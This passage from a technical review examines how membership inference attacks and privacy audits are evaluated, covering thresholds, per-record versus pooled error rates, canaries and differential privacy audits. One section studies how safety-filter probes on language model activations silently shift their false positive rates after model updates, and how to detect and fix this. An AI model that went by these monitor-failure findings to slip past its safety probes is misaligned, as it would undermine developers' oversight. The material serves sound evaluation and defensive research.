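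These tests favoured the attacker, because the shadow models had the same architecture and training recipe as the target and their data came from the same distribution. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by He and colleagues that thresholds set on shadow models transfer poorly to other datasets and architectures. An attacker who has to guess the recipe could therefore miss the nominal FPR by more than these tests found.

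### When the evaluator has the labels

Target-set thresholds are reasonable in an audit, where developers know which records they trained their model on and want to know the most an attacker could learn from its scores. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues accept the target-set threshold as an upper bound for this purpose. On the records tested, no other threshold on the same scores catches more members without exceeding the chosen FPR. The bound applies only to the attack being used, so a stronger attack could reveal more.

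The target-set threshold also makes the measured TPR noisier. On the baseline models at a nominal FPR of 0.001%, the average TPR was almost the same with target-set thresholds (3.96%) as with shadow-set ones (3.99%), but the standard deviation between targets was 1.06 percentage points rather than 0.16. This is because a target-set threshold depends on the highest non-member score in each model, while the shadow-set threshold is a median over 255 other models and varies little between targets. Auditors who have already trained shadow models can therefore also report the TPR and achieved FPR at the shadow-set threshold. They need those figures anyway for any claim about what an outside attacker could do.

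### Frozen thresholds after a model update

Developers face the same problem when a safety filter uses a probe, because an updated model may produce different activations for the same prompt. If the developer keeps the old probe and threshold, the achieved FPR can change even if the prompts stay the same.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this change for 16 updates of publicly available language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which made 18 cases. In each case they trained a probe to recognise harmful prompts from the old model's activations, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the same probe and threshold to the new model. They averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into one part for setting the threshold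 and another for testing it.

The FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. The table shows five of these cases.

| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before | TPR after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B to its instruction-tuned version | 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
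| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one late training stage to the next | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the largest rise, the average FPR went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) The AUC fell by 0.0058 in that case and never changed by more than that in the others. After the Mistral-7B-Instruct update, the FPR fell instead, and the probe lost half its detections. Users would have noticed only that it wrongly flagged fewer of their prompts, so their complaints wouldn't have revealed the problem.

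A developer who monitored AUC would have missed all of these changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counts an update as seriously harmful to a probe if the AUC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. None of the 18 cases meets either criterion. Duan found falls of at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests after quantisation (storing a model's weights or activations at lower precision), but in 43% to 54% after different kinds of fine-tuning. The low figure for quantisation is good evidence that the probes could still rank prompts, but it doesn't establish that a frozen threshold would keep its FPR. Duan's measurements of the TPR at FPRs of 1% and 5% don't establish this either, because holding the FPR fixed allows the threshold to move.

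Sampling error complicates Shire and Kim's results too. When 1,000 benign prompts set a 1% threshold, about ten exceed it, so the achieved FPR will often be off by a third even without an update. Shire and Kim therefore also tested whether the frozen threshold missed its target by clearly more than it had before the update. At a 1% target, the threshold did so in two (Mistral-7B and Gemma-2) of the seven updates they tested on one dataset. At 5%, where about 50 prompts exceed the threshold, it did so in six of the seven. The smaller sampling error at 5% did not fully account for the difference, and they had no other explanation.

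The results also depend on which updates were tested. Eight of the ten large rises came from nine cases that Shire and Kim chose without a written rule. Most of those replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which is a bigger change than a routine update. For the other nine cases, they fixed a selection rule before seeing any results. The FPR at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. In both cases where it doubled, the text that the software adds around each prompt had also changed, so the new weights may not be the only cause. The four late training stages they tested on OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 multiplied the FPR by between 0.78 and 1.06. An ordinary update can therefore change the FPR substantially, but these results don't show that such changes are common.

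### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes using just the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. If these are μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their two-moment model converts each old benign score x to

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

and counts how many of the converted scores reach the old threshold. This moves and stretches the old distribution but keeps its shape, including any irregularity in the tail.

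Suppose benign scores follow a normal curve, so the threshold for a 1% FPR lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises to 3.4%. If it instead increases the standard deviation by 20%, the FPR rises to 2.6%. Both changes together raise it to 6.4%. A change in spread can also leave AUC unchanged, because stretching all the scores by the same factor preserves their order.

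Before they had any results for the nine rule-selected updates, Shire and Kim recorded predictions about how well the model would fit. They tested seven layers of each language model, which gave 63 combinations of update and layer. The two-moment model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in FPR in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% for a version that used only the change in the mean. Most combinations were easy to match because their FPR had changed little. Among the 22 where the FPR changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the success rates were 77% and 41%, respectively. The model can explain these changes only after the update, because it needs the updated mean and standard deviation of the same prompts.

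A developer can turn the idea into a check by running stored benign prompts through the new model and calculating the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The check uses these to fit a normal curve, then compares the share of the curve above the old threshold before and after the update. Shire and Kim tried it on 156 combinations of update and layer. It flagged 92% of the combinations where the FPR on other benign prompts had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged 2% of the large changes. Counting the stored prompts above the old threshold did about as well as the normal-curve check, flagging 94% and clearing 89%.

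Counting is the better choice at a 1% target because it requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. At a 0.1% target, only about one of 1,000 stored prompts would exceed the threshold, so we would learn very little from the count. The normal-curve check would still give a stable estimate, but it could be several times too high or too low if the tail isn't normal.

### Resetting the threshold

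The simplest repair is to run stored benign prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that 1% of them exceed. The developer keeps the old probe and needs no new labels. In the nine cases chosen without a written rule, Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold brought the FPR, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset removes the error caused by the update but not the sampling error, because with 1,000 prompts the new threshold depends on about ten scores.

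Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral-7B update, the probe caught 79.1% of harmful prompts at the frozen threshold, but it also wrongly flagged 15% of benign ones. With the threshold reset to an FPR of 1%, it caught 35.1%, slightly less than the 39.6% it caught before the update. The rise in detections at the frozen threshold came entirely from the higher FPR.

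The stored prompts must resemble the benign prompts the filter receives in use. Even then, the overall rate can stay stable while the rate for particular kinds of prompt changes. After an update of Phi-3-mini, the FPR on a general dataset rose by a factor of only 1.2, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many safe prompts worded to resemble harmful ones.

Unlabelled live traffic is a riskier substitute for stored benign prompts, because some of it is harmful. Shire and Kim tried setting the new threshold to flag the same share of all traffic as the old one had. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts made up more of the flagged traffic, and the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target. The filter also missed more harmful prompts.

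Duan proposed a different repair, which learns to convert the new model's activations into the form the old probe expects. It restored the AUC well enough to meet Duan's standard in all 111 cases that needed repair. Shire and Kim applied this kind of repair to the nine cases. At the old threshold, the FPR was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine with one conversion method and in six with another. A developer who uses this repair still has to measure the FPR and may have to reset the threshold.

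The guarantee of Tong and colleagues' rank rule no longer holds if an update changes the distribution of scores. A reset can also restore this guarantee, but only if the fresh scores come from representative and independent prompts. For an FPR limit of 0.1%, the rule needs at least 2,995 negatives, three times as many as Shire and Kim used for each reset. Berlin recommends 64,000 negatives to estimate the rate to within 25%.

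When several systems use the same detector's scores, each may have its own threshold. Berlin's method converts the raw scores to a common scale on which 0.3 always means an FPR of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. The developer recalculates the conversion from benign scores at each release, so a system that blocks everything above 0.5 can keep that setting. The conversion worked on new data in Berlin's test, but the test used only one version of the fraud detector, so it did not measure how well the conversion works when the detector changes. The scale also extends to FPRs of 0.001% and below, where 59,706 benign transactions are too few to set a threshold, so the method extrapolates from the highest observed scores. Berlin estimates that setting the 0.001% point to within 50% would take about 1.5 million benign cases.

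## Rates pooled over examples and rates for one example

In most of the membership inference results so far, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% is a pooled rate, which is a rate over records. The evaluator scores thousands of non-members on one trained model, and the attack wrongly flags one in a thousand of them. A per-record rate is instead a rate over training runs. The evaluator picks one record, trains thousands of models without it, and counts how often the attack wrongly flags that record.

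A developer needs the pooled rate to know what share of a training set a model exposes. A patient who wants to know whether an attacker could tell that a hospital used their scan needs the per-record rate, because the attack's success on other people's scans doesn't matter to them. Filters have the same two rates. A filter that flags 10% of the benign exchanges from 1% of its users and none from anyone else has a pooled FPR of 0.1%, if all users send the same number of messages.

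Repeating the training doesn't by itself produce per-record rates. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a many-run evaluation that draws a new record for each run, flips a coin to decide whether to include it, and trains a model. The runs are independent, which keeps the statistics simple, but the FPR is still an average over records.

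### The cost of a per-record rate

LiRA usually trains each shadow model on a random half of the data, so about 128 of 256 shadow models are trained without a given record. If the attack flags the record on none of those 128, the exact form of the rule of three shows only that the record's own FPR is below about 2.3%. A record with an FPR of 1%, ten times the usual target, would produce no false positives on 128 models 28% of the time.

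Bounding the rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 models trained without the record, or about 6,000 in all. Carlini and colleagues reported six minutes per CIFAR-10 model, so training them one after another takes 25 days. To get ten false positives on average, an evaluator needs 20,000 models, which take 83 days. The same models can be used to test every record in the dataset, but testing more records doesn't make the rate for any one of them more precise.

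### One record at 99.9% and an average of 4%

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, made this measurement with 20,000 CIFAR-10 models. Each model trained on a random half of the 50,000 images, and every image was in the training set of exactly 10,000 models. They chose 64 models at random as LiRA's shadow models and attacked the other 19,936. They then used the same scores to calculate both rates:

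- For the pooled rate, they took one model at a time and set a threshold that 0.1% of its non-members exceeded. The true positive rate (TPR), averaged over all the models, was 4%.
- For the per-record rates, they took one image at a time and set a threshold that it exceeded on 0.1% of the models trained without it. For the most vulnerable image, the TPR was 99.9%.

The threshold for the 99.9% TPR is set using about ten false positives, because about 9,968 of the attacked models had not trained on the image. The result is still solid, despite this small count. If the image's scores follow two normal curves with equal spread, a TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1% puts their means 6.2 standard deviations apart. The threshold's true FPR could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%, but over that range the TPR would only vary from 99.8% to 99.95%. Choosing the highest of 50,000 estimates also favours a lucky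 one, but an image with a true TPR of 99% would have a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points, so luck can't explain the gap between 4% and 99.9%.

The thresholds are less realistic because Aerni and colleagues set each one using the image's own scores on nearly 20,000 models. An attacker with 64 shadow models couldn't do that. This matters little for the most vulnerable images, where almost any threshold between the two curves would work, but it could matter for images whose curves overlap more.

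Many of the vulnerable images are mislabelled or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. Aerni and colleagues describe an extreme case of this unevenness, an imaginary training algorithm called "name and shame" that publishes whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 25,000 members, identifying that person raises the pooled TPR by 0.004 percentage points, and adding more protected records shrinks the increase further. Pooled TPR can therefore show that an attack exposes a few hundred people, but not that it exposes a single person.

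### Canaries as a cheaper substitute

Few researchers can train 20,000 models to test a defence. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend inserting canaries, which are records designed to be about as vulnerable as the worst real ones, and pooling only the canaries' scores. They used 500 canaries and 64 models, and randomly chose whether to include each canary in each training set. That gives about 16,000 negative scores, 16 of which exceed a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%.

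The measured TPR depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 500 random images, it would have been close to the pooled 4%. The 500 most vulnerable real images gave only 63%, because vulnerability falls quickly after the first few. Images with random wrong labels gave an ROC curve close to that of the single most vulnerable image. Canaries also shouldn't resemble one another. If an evaluator inserts hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model learns that boats can be on land, and no single picture stands out.

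The table compares pooled and canary results for several defences at an FPR of 0.1%. DP-SGD is a training method that limits each record's influence on every update and adds random noise. To keep the model accurate, Aerni and colleagues used so little noise that the method's formal guarantee was meaningless.

| Training method | Pooled TPR, standard LiRA | Canary TPR, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
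| No defence | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| SELENA (learns from models that did not train on the record) | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| RelaxLoss (stops the training loss from falling too low) | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| HAMP (randomises the confidence it reports) | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| Distillation on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD with little noise | 2.2% | 9.5% |

Distillation has the lowest pooled TPR but exposes nearly three quarters of its canaries. DP-SGD looks no better than RelaxLoss on the pooled measure but far better on the canaries. The canary column also uses attacks adapted to each defence, so the choice of records doesn't explain the whole difference between the two measures. For example, HAMP's random confidences defeat standard LiRA but not an attack that uses only the predicted labels.

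A developer may also want to know which real records are at risk. Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, rank records by how much their loss varied during training, which requires no extra models. Of the 250 CIFAR-10 records they ranked highest, LiRA flagged 92% at a pooled FPR of 0.1%. LiRA flagged 2,435 of the 25,000 members overall, so it would have flagged about 10% of a random selection. However, they call a record vulnerable if LiRA flags it on one model at a threshold shared by all records. That is weaker evidence than a high per-record TPR, because LiRA might not flag the same record after a different training run.

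### How a shared threshold divides the false positives

A pooled FPR is the average of the per-record FPRs at the same threshold. Jälkö and colleagues prove this in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*. The pooled FPR is the probability that a random record, scored on a random model trained without it, exceeds the threshold τ. Fixing the record first and then averaging over records gives

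FPR(τ) = average over records x of FPR_x(τ)

and the same argument applies to the TPR. A pooled FPR of 0.1% therefore allows some records to have an FPR of 1% or more, provided that others have almost none.

This worked example assumes that an attacker using LiRA knows each record's two score distributions exactly, and that both are normal with the same standard deviation. Training on a record raises its mean score by 2 standard deviations for 10% of the records and by 0.5 for the other 90%. The attacker applies one likelihood-ratio threshold to all records, chosen to give a pooled FPR of 0.1%.

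| Records | FPR at the shared threshold | TPR at the shared threshold | TPR if every record's FPR is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed 10% | 1.0% | 37.2% | 13.8% |
| Other 90% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% | 0.5% |
| All | 0.1% | 3.7% | 1.8% |

Nearly all the false positives fall on the exposed records, because a high likelihood ratio is almost impossible for the other 90%, whether or not the model trained on them. The pooled TPR is twice the average TPR the attacker would get by holding each record to an FPR of 0.1%.

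Jälkö and colleagues found the same overestimate in experiments. They compared pooled results from smaller numbers of models with a reference, the average per-record TPR from 4,096 models. The targets were a model for census data and several fine-tuned image classifiers. Pooling the raw LiRA scores gave a higher TPR than the reference. The comparison used an FPR of 1%, at which about 20 of the 2,048 models trained without a record would produce a false positive. At 0.1%, only about two would, so even this reference would be too noisy for any single record.

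Their remedy is to rescale each record's score s before pooling:

s′ = ± (s − μ_out) / σ_out

As in offline LiRA, μ_out and σ_out come from models trained without the record. With this sign, a higher score indicates membership. Non-member scores then follow the same standard normal distribution for every record, so a threshold of 3.09 gives each record an FPR of 0.1%. In the experiments, the rescaled results followed the reference closely even with 64 models. However, as with any fitted tail, a record whose scores have heavier tails than the normal distribution will still exceed the target FPR.

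Whether pooling raw scores is a mistake depends on the question. An attacker with a list of candidates wants to find the most members for a given number of false alarms, and by the Neyman–Pearson argument a shared threshold on the exact likelihood ratio achieves this. The 3.7% in the example is what that attacker would get, but it overestimates how exposed the average person is when everyone's false positive rate is equally low.

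### Training sets drawn from one pool

The second problem that Jälkö and colleagues identify affects even per-record rates. In theory, each shadow model trains on fresh data from a wide population. In practice, researchers draw every training set from one dataset, so the sets overlap and the models resemble one another more than they should. If N is the size of each training set and N₊ the size of the pool, sampling theory gives approximately

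observed variance = true variance × (1 − N / N₊)

If N equals N₊, every training set is identical and the data contribute no variation. With the usual random halves, the factor is 0.5, so the standard deviation is about 29% too small and the distance between a record's two curves, measured in standard deviations, is about 41% too large.

This has a large effect at low FPRs. In the worked example, an exposed record whose means are 2 standard deviations apart would appear to have a gap of 2.83. Its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would rise from 13.8% to 39.7%, while its AUC would rise only from 0.92 to 0.98.

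The simple correction divides the observed variances by 1 − N/N₊. The evaluator must also spread out the target models' scores by the same factor, using the true membership labels, so an attacker couldn't apply the full correction. The correction goes too far if part of the variation comes from other sources, such as the random starting weights. Jälkö and colleagues therefore propose a refined version:

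observed variance = (1 − N / N₊) × variance from the data + remaining variance

The evaluator can solve for the two parts by training models at two values of N/N₊. In tests on 100 records from each of two datasets, the uncorrected AUC was too high, and the error grew as the training sets took up more of the pool. The simple correction largely fixed this on medical images. On census data, it tended to overcorrect when N/N₊ was large, and the refined version usually stayed closer to the reference.

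The LiRA results on CIFAR-10 from Carlini and colleagues and from Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues use random halves of the dataset, as do Aerni and colleagues' results from 20,000 models. These results may therefore overstate the threat from an attacker who knows only the wider population, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation comes from the data. An attacker who has the whole pool and knows that the developer trained on half of it faces the smaller variance, so the uncorrected rates are appropriate for that attacker.

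### Per-record AUC in medical models

With a few hundred models, an evaluator can't measure a per-record TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by counting, but can estimate the means and variances of the record's two curves. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, use these to calculate an AUC for each record:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

The paper, published in *Nature*, covers seven medical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms and emergency department records. For each dataset, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They scored each patient by the highest AUC among their records, since identifying one record is enough to reveal membership.

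Pooled ROC curves were close to the diagonal, but in every dataset a small group of patients had high AUCs. This group grew with model size. In a dataset of skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model. The share was about one in 1,000 with a larger model and one in 10 with the same architecture at a higher image resolution. Underrepresented groups tended to make up a larger share of the most vulnerable records than of the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid insurance were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset.

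Chance alone wouldn't produce these results. With 100 models on each side, an AUC of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. Even among 200,000 records on which the attack was no better than guessing, the highest estimate would be around 0.7. Random halves could inflate the AUCs, because the formula uses uncorrected variances. Jälkö and colleagues' simple correction would lower an AUC of 0.95 to 0.88 if all the variation came from the choice of training data.

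Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or more near-perfect success. That description is too strong for an attacker who can tolerate few false alarms. If both score distributions are normal with equal spread, an AUC of 0.95 gives a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1% and only 22% at an FPR of 0.1%. A TPR of 90% at an FPR of 0.1% would require an AUC of 0.999.

If the spreads differ, the AUC is an even poorer guide. Suppose the AUC is 0.95 and the attacker flags the record whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is 0.6% if the "in" curve is half as wide as the "out" curve, and 62% if it is twice as wide. A per-record AUC is useful for finding people at unusual risk, but authors should also publish the means and variances so that readers could estimate the TPR at the FPR they care about. That estimate would still depend on the tail being normal.

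The choice of unit also affects the experiment. Knolle and colleagues initially assigned records to training sets one at a time. They underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records, because a model trained without one of a patient's X-rays might still have trained on another.

### Differential privacy and the number of trials

Privacy auditing makes the strictest use of per-record rates. An audit tests a guarantee of differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect the result of training. A training algorithm satisfies the guarantee with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

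Pr[result in S with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S without the record] + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001. If S is the set of trained models on which an attack flags the record, the first probability is the TPR and the second is the FPR:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

These rates are taken over the randomness of training, with the rest of the dataset fixed. The inequality must hold for every record, every choice of the other data and every attack. At an FPR of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits the TPR to about 0.27% and an ε of 4 to about 5.5%. An ε of 7 or more allows almost any TPR.

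A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit by running an attack. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) gives the lower limit as ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR) when δ is negligible. If the lower limit exceeds the proven upper limit, the proof or the software contains a mistake. If it is much lower, the proven limit may be too loose or the attack too weak.

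Averaging both sides over records preserves the inequality, so pooled rates obey it too, but they reveal less. In Aerni and colleagues' experiment, the pooled TPR of 4% at an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to an ε of 3.7. The most vulnerable image gives 6.9. (These are estimates without a margin for sampling error, from models with no privacy protection.)

The number of trials limits the ε that an audit can demonstrate, however good the attack. Suppose an auditor trains n models with a record and n without it, and the attack is right every time. For 95% confidence overall, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each rate. The FPR is then at most u = 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the TPR is at least 1 − u, and the audit shows that ε is at least ln((1 − u) / u). The table is a worked example that ignores δ.

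| Perfect trials on each side | Upper limit on the FPR | Largest ε the audit can show |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% | 10.2 |

Training ten times as many models raises the largest ε an audit can demonstrate by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. Demonstrating an ε of 8 requires about 11,000 models on each side, even with a perfect attack. An audit that reports 5.6 with 1,000 models on each side may therefore have reached its limit, and the true ε could be far larger.

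The guarantee covers only the unit by which the two datasets differ. Knolle and colleagues trained some models with a guarantee for individual records. At an ε of 1, some patients had AUCs above the limit that this guarantee implies for one record. The researchers had expected this, because many patients contributed several records and the guarantee did not cover a patient's records together.

### Audits with one training run

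Training thousands of models is impractical for large systems. Steinke and colleagues showed how to obtain a valid lower limit from one:

1. Choose m canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train one model and give each canary a membership score.
3. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
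4. Count the correct guesses and find the largest ε that the count rules out at 95% confidence.

When δ is zero, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% for an ε of 1 and 98.2% for an ε of 4. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the coin makes "in" and "out" equally likely beforehand and the guarantee limits how far the trained model can shift those odds. The limit holds however the other coins land, so the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach any given total than a binomial count with that probability, even though all the guesses depend on the same model. If all 1,000 guesses are correct, the audit shows an ε of 5.8, about as much as the earlier method shows with 2,000 models.

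Real attacks do worse. Steinke and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with DP-SGD, using 5,000 canaries and an attacker who could insert artificial updates and see every intermediate model. When the proven ε was 1, 2, 4 and 8, their lower bounds on ε were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. They tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the actual confidence is somewhat below 95%.

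Weak attacks are only part of the reason for the shortfall. In a simulation with 100,000 canaries, Steinke and colleagues gave each a score of +1 or −1 plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The true ε was 4.38 at a δ of 0.00001, but the best audit gave only 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also notes that the method falls short for this kind of noise even with careful tuning.

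Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, trace the gap to three causes. They illustrate each with an imaginary algorithm that offers no privacy guarantee at all, yet can defeat a one-run audit:

- **Few exposed records.** The algorithm publishes one record chosen at random. The auditor can be sure about that record but has to guess blindly about the others.
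- **Rare failures.** The algorithm publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run will probably show nothing.
- **Interference.** The algorithm publishes only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. Someone who knows every coin but one can work out the last, while an auditor who knows none of them learns nothing useful.

Auditing over many runs doesn't have these limits. Its result approaches the true ε for any algorithm, given the right pair of datasets, the best attack and enough runs. A one-run audit can approach the true ε only if the number of records with nearly the worst possible exposure keeps growing as the auditor adds canaries. Letting the auditor skip uncertain guesses helps when few records are exposed, but it doesn't remove interference, which Keinan and colleagues consider the main obstacle for DP-SGD.

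They also tested ways to reduce it. In a simulated DP-SGD run with an ε of 2, an audit with one canary per model parameter gave an ε of 0.49 on average. Using eight canaries per parameter raised this to 0.62, because the benefit of the extra guesses outweighed the effect of the added interference. In a simpler version of the experiment, they told the auditor the true answer after each guess, which made later guesses easier. The audit with this feedback kept improving as they added canaries, while the ordinary audit got worse beyond five per parameter. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes another variant, in which the auditor guesses which canary from each set the developer used, and which can give better estimates from one run.

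A high result from a one-run audit is therefore good evidence of a leak, while a low result is weak evidence of privacy. Even and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ordinary TPRs and FPRs measured on a single model. Including one record changes the model that scores all the others, so the scores aren't independent. Using more records brings the estimates closer to the true rates only under further assumptions, for example that no single record changes the model much.

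Outsiders often can't arrange even one training run. To test a released language model, they commonly treat documents published before its training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. The FPR is then measured on newer documents than the TPR, so an attack can score well by recognising dates or topics, without detecting any effect of training. Even and colleagues instead define the FPR by the scores the older documents would have had if the developer had left them out of training. Nobody can observe these scores, so the researchers estimate them from the later documents, adjusting for measured differences between the two groups. The estimate's accuracy depends on those measurements, and the estimate fails for older documents that have no counterpart among the newer ones.

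## Differences between training runs

An interval calculated from one model's test set describes only that model. Researchers usually want to make broader claims, such as that LiRA beats another attack or that a defence lowers the detection rate, and these claims should still hold if someone retrains the model. Training is partly random, so a second model trained by the same recipe gives the same records different scores. An attack on it therefore has a different true positive rate (TPR) and flags different records.

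### Where the variation comes from

Chance enters a membership inference test in four places:

- The random seed sets the target model's starting weights, the order in which it sees the training data and any random alterations of that data. The hardware can add small differences that a fixed seed doesn't remove.
- The data split decides which records are members.
- The shadow models have seeds and splits of their own, so a new set of them gives each record slightly different "in" and "out" curves.
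- The attack may have random steps, such as training a classifier to recognise members.

The variance of a measured rate is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between runs + average variance within a run

The second part is the sampling error that confidence intervals normally cover. A bootstrap redraws the test records, but the scores in every redraw come from the same trained model. If one seed makes members unusually easy to recognise, they are easy to recognise in every redraw. Adding test records has the same limitation, because it reduces only the variance within a run.

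Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, measured how much attack results can vary with the seed alone. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-0.6B, a small language model, on clinical notes with three different seeds. The data split, training settings, test records and reference model (the model before fine-tuning) stayed the same. They ran five attacks on each version. Their own attack, HT-MIA, selects the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts least well and counts how many became more probable through fine-tuning. The other four use the fine-tuned model's loss on the text, either alone or compared with the reference model's loss (Ratio), the text's compressed size (Zlib) or the loss on a lower-case copy. The table gives the AUCs.

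| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HT-MIA | 0.884 | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| Ratio | 0.868 | 0.807 | 0.809 |
| Loss | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.742 |
| Zlib | 0.784 | 0.715 | 0.716 |
| Lowercase | 0.733 | 0.662 | 0.663 |

Every AUC was about 0.06 or 0.07 lower with the two new seeds than with seed 42, which Jawad and colleagues used for their main results. This drop was more than 20 times the bootstrap standard deviation from resampling one run, which was 0.002 to 0.003. The order of the five attacks stayed the same.

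Three seeds are too few to estimate how much results usually vary between training runs. Seeds 7 and 13 agree almost exactly, while seed 42 is far from both. Three draws from a normal distribution would be this lopsided only about 2% to 5% of the time, depending on the attack. This may be a coincidence, but an unnoticed difference between the original run and the two reruns would produce the same pattern.

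The test also measured only AUC, and the relative change in TPR at a low false positive rate (FPR) could be larger. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a fall in AUC from 0.884 to 0.828 would halve the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, from 8.1% to 4.0%.

The variation between runs was smaller for the 256 image classifiers that Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, each attacked at a threshold taken from the others. For LiRA with a shared variance at a nominal FPR of 0.1%, the baseline models had a mean TPR of 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points. Sampling error from having only 25,000 members per model accounts for at most 0.18 points of that, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for differences between the models. The regularised models had a mean TPR of 3.5%, and the same calculation leaves about 0.4 points. The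 remaining standard deviation is about 3% of the mean TPR for the baseline models and 11% for the regularised ones.

### How far the flagged records overlap

Two runs can have the same TPR and still flag different records. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment on regularised CIFAR-10 models 12 times. Each run used a new seed and retrained all 256 models, and each model served once as the target. They compared the flagged records using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of records flagged in every compared run by the number flagged in at least one.

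| Nominal FPR | Flagged per run | Flagged in both runs of a pair | Jaccard, pairs | Flagged in all 12 runs | Flagged in at least one run | Jaccard, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1,548 | 954 | 49.8% | 367 | 4,833 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 6,347 | 4,239 | 52.1% | 2,748 | 18,132 | 15.2% |

(The figures for single runs and pairs are averages. The Jaccard similarities for pairs are averages of 66 separate ratios, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the average counts.)

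Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the flagged sets are highly unstable, citing the fall in similarity from about 50% to 7.6%. But the similarity across all runs can only fall as runs are added, because a single miss excludes a record from the overlap. Suppose each record in a group has a two-in-three chance of being flagged in each run, independently of the other runs. Two runs would then both flag 4/9 of the group, and at least one would flag 8/9, so the similarity would be 50%. Across 12 runs, it would be (2/3)^12, or 0.8%.

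The measured 7.6% is about ten times as high, so the records can't all have the same chance of being flagged. To match the 1,548 records flagged per run, the example group would need 2,322 records. About 18 of them would be flagged in all 12 runs, and almost all would be flagged at least once. In the measured runs, 367 records were flagged every time and 4,833 at least once. Some records must therefore have a very high chance of being flagged in a run, and thousands must have a low one.

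The stable core also makes up more than 7.6% of the records flagged in a single run. The 367 records are 24% of those flagged in an average run at a false positive rate of 0.001%, and the 2,748 are 43% at 0.1%. On average, a record flagged in one run had a 62% chance of being flagged in a second run at 0.001% and a 67% chance at 0.1%.

### What counts as flagged in a run

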